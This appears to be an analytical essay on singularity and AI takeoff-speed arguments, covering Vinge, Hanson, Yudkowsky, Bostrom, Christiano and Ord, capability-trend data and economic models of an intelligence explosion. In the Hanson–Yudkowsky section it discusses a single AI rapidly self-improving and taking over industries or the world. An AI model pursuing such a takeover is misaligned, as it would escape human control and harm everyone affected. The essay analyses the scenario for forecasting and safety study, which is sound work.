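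Vinge again relied on faster simulation to explain the speed of the transition. He wrote that people adapt several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection, and that machines might produce a similar speed-up over people. He told More that he expected the transition to be "superfast" but hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer.

In a later message, Vinge divided the possible futures into three: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. On 15 September 1998 he ranked specific scenarios by likelihood, though he said it was foolish to bet so early. He put a very hard takeoff first, starting in networks of many small computers. He ranked second a scenario in which there is no singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Two routes that combined people with computers tied for third.

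Hanson gave up the next day, concluding that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's first point is about what people can create and when, and his second is about how well anyone could understand the results, but neither includes a rate of change. The singularity would fit the definition whether the transition took a day or a century, so no evidence about speed could count against it. Hanson complained that Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not elaborate on or defend them.

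Hanson's criticism was a little harsh, since Vinge had given a reason for his opinion and had ranked a fast transition as the most likely outcome. Vinge had also acknowledged that his scenarios were not consistent with one another. But Hanson was right that the reason was only an analogy and did not indicate how much faster progress would become. Others continued to treat speed as essential. Ten years later, IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008) described superintelligent machines advancing "from generation to generation in weeks or days".

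### Signs for and against

Vinge was more willing than many forecasters to say what would show that he was wrong. In *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired, he said that if his ideas were right, the singularity would happen within 50 years, and that otherwise 50 years would probably be long enough to show in detail why it could not. In his 1993 essay, he suggested that hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he advised programmers not to trust any extrapolated trend, however sophisticated, but to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each.

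Vinge considered the way people create software one of the best signs of whether a singularity was coming. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against it if programmers continued to engineer large systems step by step. If they turned to less predictable methods modelled on biology, he thought it was probably on its way, and that within ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. In his 2005 talk he listed evolution, training and teaching among the possible new ways to program. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes the opposite outcome, an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody learns to use more powerful hardware and companies stop improving it.

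The table compares the main signs with the situation in late 2026.

| Sign | What it would suggest | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers train or evolve the most powerful software (1998, 2005) | Singularity | Developers train all the leading AI models |
| Research groups no longer lack skilled people (1998) | Singularity | AI does a growing share of research at the leading AI companies |
| Automation causes lasting unemployment (1993, 1998) | Singularity | Too early to tell |
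| Demand for better hardware weakens (2005, 2007) | No singularity | Demand from AI data centres has made memory chips scarce |
| Big software projects fail more and more spectacularly (2007) | No singularity | AI often completes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| General assemblers remain out of reach (2007) | No singularity | Nobody has built one |

Vinge was most clearly right about the first sign. In 2012, fourteen years after he wrote about it, a trained neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most AI researchers soon adopted the method. The sign about hardware has also appeared. IDC, a market research company, says supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available memory capacity.

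The evidence on unemployment is harder to interpret, because Vinge meant a persistent loss of work rather than jobs moving between sectors, and it takes years to tell the two apart. The lack of assemblers gives the sceptics little support, because Vinge expected assemblers to fail in that scenario as a result of AI failing, and AI has not failed.

The 2005–2030 period has not ended. Vinge (2010) kept to those dates and described the singularity as the creation of beings that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension". AI models have not reached that standard. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues reported in *Humanity's First Exam* that the best models still made mistakes on questions that people find easy, mostly because the models misread images.

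Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on eight open-ended AI research tasks in *TasteVal*, published in October 2026. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. This supports Good's idea that machines could become better than people at designing machines, though choosing experiments is only part of that work.

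Most of these signs help to distinguish a future with superhuman machines from one without them, but they don't help much in predicting how fast the transition would be. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with people still arguing about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors. He compared its warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. On this view, several quiet years would not be evidence against a hard takeoff.

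Vinge's later reasons for expecting a hard takeoff were still analogies. In a 2008 essay that Gizmodo quotes, he cited the rise of humans and the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes in 2003. But the worm only copied itself, so its speed doesn't show how quickly a program can improve.

By 2010 Vinge preferred a comparison with the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He thought the coming era might produce as much variety in decades, which is still much longer than the "month or two" in his 1993 essay. Visible progress in AI since 2012 has so far looked more like his soft takeoff, though it does not rule out a sudden change later.

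## Is human-level intelligence a special point?

Vinge, Good and Yudkowsky expected progress to change around the point where machines match people, although More doubted that the step beyond it would be quick. Anyone who treats human level as a threshold has to explain why the level of ability that evolution happened to reach in one species of ape should matter for machines.

### Walsh's question

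Walsh objects that human-level intelligence is not a single point. People vary widely in intelligence, so an advocate of the singularity would have to say whether runaway growth begins when machines pass the average person or the cleverest person who ever lived. He accepts that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point but sees no reason why it should be the human level.

Advocates often answer that people are the only animals able to design intelligent machines. Walsh replies that this assumes what they need to prove, because people may not be clever enough to design a machine that could start a runaway process. The physicist Max Tegmark, as reported in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), answers instead that people cannot redesign their brains, while a machine could redesign both its software and its hardware. His answer resembles Yudkowsky's reply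 to More. This ability might well speed up a machine's development, but the machine could gain it long before or long after it matched people at everything else.

A better reason to think human level is special is that people currently do the work. A machine slightly worse than a researcher can only assist, while one slightly better could take the researcher's place, and its owners could run thousands of copies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review of arguments about artificial general intelligence, replies that people vary in skill and jobs consist of many tasks, so machines overtake people in one task at a time. It adds that copying makes little difference by itself. Millions of people can install a better audio player as soon as it is released, but they already have players that are only slightly worse. The review found none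 of the arguments for a large discontinuity convincing, though it treated the question as open.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's argument more carefully. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI+ will soon follow, and that AI++ will soon follow AI+, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops this.

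The step from AI to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it would not make the children more intelligent. Nor is copying a brain into a computer, because a more accurate copy is still a copy of the same mind. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so if they reach human level by such a method, there is no reason to expect them to get stuck there.

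Walsh doubted that improving the method would be so easy. He wrote that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but that this had not made them any better at improving neural networks. The objection was fair in 2016, but it is weaker now that AI models can choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts.

Chalmers's step from AI+ to AI++ relies on a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He acknowledges that the thesis might fail. If each generation's gain were only half the last, for instance, the machines' intelligence would level off.

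Even if every premise is true, the argument does not show that human level is a threshold. Chalmers points out that a machine well below human level could start the same process if it could improve itself. By "soon" he means within decades, and he bases any faster timetable on the extra assumption that the machines will run on much faster hardware. His argument is a good reason to expect machines to pass human level without stopping, but they could do so at a steady pace.

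### Humans and chimpanzees

People and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived six or seven million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and otherwise similar, but only people have built cities and power stations. Those who argue for a sudden jump in AI capability infer that a small improvement near human level can enormously increase what a mind achieves. If evolution produced that improvement with relatively few genetic changes, AI developers might find it too, perhaps just by making their models larger.

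The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", which Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) quotes at length. Christiano argued that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build on one another's knowledge. Simple changes might therefore have made them far better at these things, but there had been little selection pressure for those changes earlier. AI developers try to make their systems useful all along, so usefulness should rise more steadily.

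Even Christiano's gradual takeoff would involve extraordinarily fast growth. He predicted that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year, more than five times the 1995 rate. He gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

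In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that an earlier system can contain nearly all of a technology and have almost none of its effects. An hour before Fermi's pile became critical, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design, yet they have had nothing like 10 per cent of the human impact. This is a strong answer to anyone who expects a slightly worse machine to have a slightly smaller effect. However, Fermi's group used measurements of the nearly critical pile to predict the layer at which it would become critical. Yudkowsky has no similar measurement to show how close a machine is to the human kind of generality.

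Ngo objects that AI developers may overlook simple improvements, just as evolution did. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book in 1969. Developers also aim at usefulness less directly than Christiano suggests, since they train models on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks. Ngo put the chance that people would keep pursuing every simple but powerful improvement at 30 per cent, and called all such estimates very rough.

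Language models allow a crude test of the idea that a larger brain is enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2024, Alibaba released its coding model Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that loosely correspond to connections in a brain.

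| Parameters (billions) | ECI score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.3 |
| 1.5 | 102.4 |
| 3 | 107.2 |
| 7 | 112.7 |
| 14 | 116.1 |
| 32 | 119.2 |

Tripling the size of the smallest model added 15 points to its score. At the large end of the range, tripling the size added only about four points, less than the best models now gain in four months. The comparison has obvious weaknesses, since these are specialised models and the smallest one's score is very uncertain. But in these results the gains shrank as the models grew, with no sign of a leap like the one between chimpanzees and people.

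The human advantage also took a long time to appear. People with brains about as large as ours have existed for at least 200,000 years, and for more than nine-tenths of that time they all lived by hunting and gathering. Much of a modern engineer's advantage over a chimpanzee comes from knowledge that other people worked out and passed on.

### Language and general reasoning

Perhaps language, or the ability to reason about any subject, is something that a mind either has or lacks. Parrots can pronounce words, but no nonhuman animal seems to have even a simple version of human language. The physicist David Deutsch has compared the human ability to explain things to number systems, where a small change in the rules can turn a system that runs out of symbols into one that can express any number.

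Culture might take off abruptly for a mathematical reason. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − *q*) learners before someone gets it wrong. Ngo cites work by the biologists Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland on this effect. Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the average chain from 10 learners to 20, and at 99 per cent it reaches 100. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more valuable.

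Ngo considers three explanations for why other species lack advanced culture. It may have been of little use to them (40 per cent likely to be the main reason), evolution may not have selected for it directly (45 per cent), or it may have been too complex for them to acquire (15 per cent). The second explanation supports Christiano's view, while the other two suggest that an AI could improve quickly once it had the necessary basic skills.

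Machines can benefit from culture before they reach human level. Developers train language models on text that people have accumulated over centuries, and they can copy a trained model exactly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with human evolution for a related reason. Animals lose almost everything they have learned when they die, so humans gained enormously when culture let them pass on their knowledge. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so they have no comparable gain left to make.

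Deutsch's idea is harder to test because it concerns what a mind could eventually do, not how quickly or reliably. Any general-purpose computer from the 1950s could run a modern program, given enough memory and time. Language models acquired language and reasoning gradually. Early ones wrote fluent nonsense, later ones answered factual questions, and current ones solve research problems but still fail at some things that people find easy.

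### A missing insight

If intelligence depends on one simple idea, the last step to human level could be very large. AI Impacts lists reasons to think it does, such as how quickly evolution arrived at human intelligence and the possibility that other intellectual work requires little beyond the thinking needed for the board game Go. It replies that people have discovered many simple ideas, yet large discontinuities are still rare. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering adds that intelligence resembles an economy or a modern computer, which has many interacting parts, so a breakthrough in one part leaves the others unchanged. Flight and nuclear weapons, by contrast, depended on much simpler physical principles.

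Ngo suggests how a single insight could have a much larger effect in AI than elsewhere. If new ideas mostly help researchers use computing power, an idea found late, when computing is plentiful, will produce a bigger jump than the same idea found early. If ideas and computing can substitute for each other, growth in computing will smooth out the effect. Ngo thought AI had probably moved from the second situation towards the first.

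A recent case supports a moderate version of this. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Until then, the best ECI score had been rising by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have since gained 14 points a year. The first reasoning model to hold the record, o1-mini, scored about four points above the older trend, which put it roughly eight months ahead. The idea brought a small jump and a large, lasting increase in the rate of progress. By November 2026 the best score was more than four years ahead of the old trend.

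Such a change is easy to miss at first. In its first weeks, it looked like eight months of ordinary progress, and only later scores showed how much faster the trend had become. The change also happened while models were far worse than people at many kinds of work.

### Automating the last part of a job

Suppose an AI does a growing share of an office's work at negligible cost, and people do the rest. Output per employee rises enormously before the work is fully automated. The arithmetic is the same as for a nanofactory that makes nearly all of its own parts. Complete automation is still a real threshold, because the office then no longer needs people and its output depends only on how many computers it has.

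For some jobs, though, automating nearly all of the work is worth very little. A taxi that can drive itself 99 per cent of the time may still need a driver in the seat, so its owner saves no wages until it can handle the last 1 per cent. AI Impacts notes that by the time cars are safe enough to drive alone in all conditions, they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could then improve suddenly, because a human driver cannot use the quick reactions of a computer that still steers badly.

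AI Impacts replies that new processes often replace old ones without causing large discontinuities. Machines usually help people before they replace them, as satellite navigation helped drivers. A taxi company can also start by using self-driving cars on easy roads in good weather. Different jobs will be fully automated at different times, so total employment could change gradually even if each occupation changed suddenly, just as forests that collapse at different temperatures can produce a gradual overall decline.

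The review also offers an economic reason to expect smooth progress in what people care about. Suppose current guns fire at 100 metres per second, and a gun that reaches 500 is worth a hundred times as much as a slower one. Manufacturers will spend heavily to reach 500 as soon as they can, even at nearly a hundred times the cost. The speed of guns then jumps without a jump in their value for money. This argument holds only if people can foresee the threshold and reach it by spending more. Aircraft designers in 1903 could not have crossed the Atlantic however much they spent, and the speed of a crossing jumped when aircraft had the range.

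Davidson measures an interval instead of treating human level as a point. In a report written after the one on explosive growth, he defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He gave even odds that this would take less than three years, and a 10 per cent chance that it would take less than three months. The last tasks can still be decisive under this definition, but a forecaster has to say how much longer they take to automate than the others.

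### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that larger language models had abilities that smaller ones lacked, and called these abilities emergent. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters. Performance on such tasks seemed impossible to extrapolate from smaller models.

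Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and the model must get all of them right. If it gets each symbol right with probability *p*, its score is *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one symbol right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
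| 98% | 82% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers.

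A jump can still matter. An engineer who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is nearly correct, so the all-or-nothing score may be a better measure of usefulness. But partial credit gives a warning, because it shows improvement before the useful ability appears. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found another way to get this warning. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, they could then predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

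Later work suggests that scoring is not the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's overall error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when they used continuous scores. Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed a reason in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random starting values, and tested them on tasks such as handling longer sequences than they had seen in training. Some copies learned the general rule and others failed, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually as the models grew, but a researcher who trained only one copy of each size could see a sudden breakthrough.

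An individual model can gain an ability abruptly, but this is weak evidence that human level is special. The reported jumps occur at many different model sizes and in skills as different as adding numbers and distinguishing the meanings of a word. An advocate would need evidence that many important abilities appear together near human level.

### Passing human level in practice

Machines have passed the best people in several fields, at very different speeds. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from amateur tournament level in 1967 to Deep Blue's victory over the world champion in 1997. The largest jump that AI Impacts points out in its chess data came ten years later and equalled a little over five years of earlier progress. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating one of the world's best players within a few years. The program that won, DeepMind's AlphaGo, combined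 neural networks with search. The speed in each case depended on the methods and money available, and neither record has an obvious break at the level of the best human player.

Recent progress in mathematics has been faster still. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, and that GPT-5.5, released five months later, scored about 75 per cent. On the ECI, the two models differ by less than nine points, about one and a half times the usual gain over five months. If the odds of solving a problem double with every 1.8 points, a steady rise of that size is enough to lift a score from 10 per cent to 75. A test whose problems are all of similar difficulty can make smooth progress look like a leap.

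From September 2024 to June 2026, the record ECI scores stayed close to a straight line. None of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models was much more than two points from the line, or about eight weeks of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, then reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, had scored 174, above the earlier trend. Extending Epoch AI's line to that date gives 167.9, with a 90 per cent range that reaches just under 174.

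Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points, or five months, ahead of trend. This is the clearest departure from the trend since reasoning models appeared, and it may be the start of another acceleration. But it is near the limit of what chance could produce, and it came after a summer when no new model beat the June record. GPT-6.2 Astra soon roughly matched Fable 5.2.

Five months is far less than the century of progress that AI Impacts required for a large discontinuity, but that standard makes little sense for such a fast trend. Even a ten-year jump on the ECI would take about 142 points, more than the difference between the weakest and strongest models Epoch has scored since 2023. A better test is whether later models return to the old trend line, continue along a higher one, or rise more steeply.

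The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) cannot show what happens at human level, because no point on its scale marks that level. Its points have no natural unit, so a straight line on this scale need not mean steady gains in usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Machines can be far above human level in one kind of work and below it in another, so there may be no single date on which they pass it.

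### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in their 2025 essay "AGI is not a milestone", arguing that no level of capability will cause sudden effects when AI reaches it. The first nuclear explosion was an unmistakable event with immediate consequences, whereas people cannot even agree on whether a given system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said he thought it was AGI, but no sudden change in the economy followed.

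Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to depend on how quickly people put it to use. Companies have to develop products, reorganise their work and learn which tasks they can safely hand over, which has taken decades with earlier general-purpose technologies. They also distinguish a system's capability from the power people give it. A very capable system with no access to money, machinery or other computers can do little in the world.

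The o3 example is weak evidence, since it shows only that a model some people called AGI did not transform the economy, and a more capable one still might. The argument about adoption is much stronger, and it fits the long delays More noticed between the arrival of business computers and clear gains in productivity.

The best answer is that an AI company can use a new model in its own research with hardly any adoption by the rest of the economy. It can start on the day the model finishes training, without waiting for customers or regulators, because it already has the computers, the data and staff who know how to use the model. If the model then made research much faster, its successors could become far more capable while most businesses were still learning to use the previous version. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that research has bottlenecks too, such as the computing power and time that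 experiments require. The argument from AI research works only if human-level ability in that field matters more than human-level ability in general, and if each gain in research leads to another large enough to keep the process going.

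## When self-improvement would run away

The most specific threshold anyone has proposed is the point at which AI contributes so much to AI research that each advance speeds up the next. Its advocates have described it with equations, so critics can check which assumptions lead to runaway progress.

### Bostrom's crossover point

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated the growth of a machine's intelligence as a ratio:

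rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort an improvement takes. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the machine supplies most of it. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, says that he also expected human effort to increase, because a machine near human level would attract investment.

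Bostrom illustrated the idea with a small model. People supply a constant effort *c*, the machine adds effort equal to its intelligence *I*, and recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so improvements get easier as the machine gets smarter. Dividing the effort by the recalcitrance gives

*dI*/*dt* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

While the machine's own contribution is negligible, its intelligence doubles every 18 months. The first doubling after the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite 18 months after the crossover.

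Nothing abrupt happens at the crossover. In the same equation, the three doublings before it take 15.3, 13.3 and 10.5 months, and the three after it take 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Anyone able to measure the machine's intelligence would see the doublings getting shorter more than three years before the crossover.

The infinity depends on the assumption that improvements get easier. If recalcitrance stayed constant, growth would only be exponential, even with the machine doing all the work. Bostrom defended the assumption by supposing that machines had doubled in capability every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software, while the effort stayed constant. Thorstad objects that doubling the transistors on a chip does not double a computer's intelligence. He also points out that the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which suggests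 that recalcitrance has been rising.

Bostrom also suggested that a machine could improve quickly by running on more hardware or by absorbing a huge library. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* objected that such gains happen only once and had probably already been used up. That leaves the machine's own growing effort as the main reason to expect an explosion.

### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about the same feedback on a shared blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, in which "foom" means a very fast rise in the ability of a single AI.

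Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can take over most industries, and Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, yet its tools did not make it extraordinarily productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

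Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because better tools leave their users' brains as they were. An AI that found a better way to store memories could adopt it and then use its improved memory to look for the next improvement. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond instead of spending it. Technology had grown exponentially while human brains stayed roughly the same, so he expected a very different curve once brains could improve too.

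Yudkowsky acknowledged that a loop of self-improvement can also stall. A compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, can make itself perhaps 50 per cent faster by optimising its own code, but only once. EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to them and then stalled. He inferred that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because only an exactly balanced law of diminishing returns would keep it in the narrow range between the two, which he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

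Hanson replied that an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world in a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, far beyond any historical precedent. Yudkowsky said Hanson had misread him. He expected the AI to take years to reach the critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it developed nanotechnology.

Hanson's more damaging objection was that Yudkowsky's mathematics left out diminishing returns. In most growing systems, Hanson wrote, dozens of factors speed one another up, and the total still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone can get an explosion on paper by picking two factors that reinforce each other and ignoring diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answered that human thinking has many visible flaws, so a machine could go well beyond human level just by correcting them. Hanson replied that a person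 can see a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

Neither of them had measured how quickly returns diminish. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made this the central problem and called the unknown quantity the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compared it to the multiplication factor of a nuclear pile. If the factor is below 1, each small gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the world's progress, and no single system matters much. If it is far above 1 and the gains arrive quickly, one AI improves its software or acquires more computers and gets far ahead of everyone else without waiting for new chip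 factories.

Yudkowsky favoured the last case, partly because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence against steeply diminishing returns below the human level, but little evidence about returns above it. He also conceded that researchers did not understand thinking nearly well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's.

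### The condition for faster-than-exponential growth

Economists have since given the multiplication factor a more exact form. They start from a 1995 model by Charles Jones, in which the growth of technology depends on the number of researchers and on how hard new ideas are to find:

*dA*/*dt* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent *β* is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

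Now let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given computer can do, and suppose that AI does all the research. With a fixed stock of computers *C*, the amount of research labour is *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

*dA*/*dt* = *kA*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

The constant *k* only sets the pace. Growth is exponential if *r* is 1, slower than exponential if *r* is below 1, and faster if *r* is above 1. An explosion therefore occurs if *λ* is larger than *β*, because the labour gained from each improvement then more than makes up for the greater difficulty of the next one. Hanson's engineer of 1998, whose tasks became 1 per cent harder with every 1 per cent gain in intelligence, was exactly on the border.

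Suppose *r* is 1.5 and both *k* and the starting value of *A* are 1. The solution is *A* = 1/(1 − *t*/2)². It reaches 4 at time 1, 100 at time 1.8 and 10,000 at time 1.98, and becomes infinite at time 2.

The ratio *λ*/*β* is the closest equivalent to the multiplication factor in a nuclear pile. Each doubling of software efficiency doubles the research labour, which eventually produces *λ*/*β* further doublings. When the multiplication factor is below 1, neutrons die out without an outside supply, but software in this model keeps improving at a ratio below 1, with each doubling taking longer than the last.

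The equation also weakens Yudkowsky's argument about the keyhole. The value of *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1, but growth can look much the same for a long time if *r* is slightly above or below 1. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take 11.7 times as long as the first doubling if *r* is 0.95, and 8.6 times as long if *r* is 1.05. An AI could therefore improve a great deal at a moderate pace without a perfect balance between feedback and diminishing returns.

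### Why the length of each step matters

In this equation, any *r* above 1 produces a finite-time singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that this result is partly an artefact of how economists write the equation.

If *A* grows at a rate *f*(*A*), the time it takes to gain a small amount *dA* is *dA*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting value *A*₀ gives the date at which *A* becomes infinite:

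*t** = ∫ *dA*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

There is a singularity if the total is finite and *f*(*A*) stays above zero however large *A* gets. For *f*(*A*) = *A*^1.5, starting from 1, the total is 2, as in the example above. For *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the total is infinite, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite itself. Starting from 2.7, *A* reaches about 15 at time 1, 1,600 at time 2 and 530 million at time 3.

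Ord suggests that such growth might arise if AI researchers benefit a little from one another's discoveries, because the output of each might then rise with the logarithm of their number. Kurzweil had preferred the same formula for a similar reason, and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the formula covers only a narrow range between exponential growth and a singularity, and slightly stronger diminishing returns would push growth out of that range.

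Ord's more important result is that *A* cannot become infinite by any date if every round of improvement takes equally long, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds fit in before then. The equations so far assume that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. Suppose *A* still starts at 1 and grows by *A*^1.5, but only once per unit of time. It goes from 1 to 2 to 4.8 to 15 to 76, so it has reached only 4.8 at time 2, when the continuous version becomes infinite.

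A singularity therefore requires generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their total to be finite. Steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, but the total for steps lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on has no limit, even though they also shrink towards zero. If the total is finite, even adding the same amount to *A* at each step leads to infinity, but no gain is large enough to make up for steps that shrink too slowly.

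Ray Solomonoff described a scenario in 1985 in which computers take over the work of improving computers, and Yudkowsky used it in 1998. It meets Ord's condition because each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. But if the first doubling takes two years, the eleventh has to take 17 hours and the twenty-first has to take one minute, which is too short a time to design, manufacture and install new chips.

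Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains would probably soon run out. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

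A minimum generation time stops *A* from becoming infinite but still allows enormous growth. Suppose each generation doubles *A*, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Without a minimum, *A* becomes infinite after 60 months. If no generation can take less than a month, *A* doubles about 17 times in the first 50 months and ten more times by month 60, which makes it 134 million times as large as at the start. Ord expects growth to follow roughly this pattern, speeding up, settling at a fast exponential rate and eventually levelling off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, would compress a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

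### Estimates of the returns to research

Researchers estimate *λ*/*β* by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency. If effort doubles every two years, and the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, each doubling of effort has produced two doublings of efficiency, so the ratio is 2.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from such data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns without more chips. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden built on this work in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They estimated the ratio at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The table shows what this range implies if the first doubling takes six months, *λ* is 1 and nothing else limits growth.

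| *λ*/*β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 9,000 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 39 per cent shorter | 1.3 years |

Davidson and Houlden also modelled the initial speed-up from automating research and the limits to how efficient software can become. They guessed that an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one.

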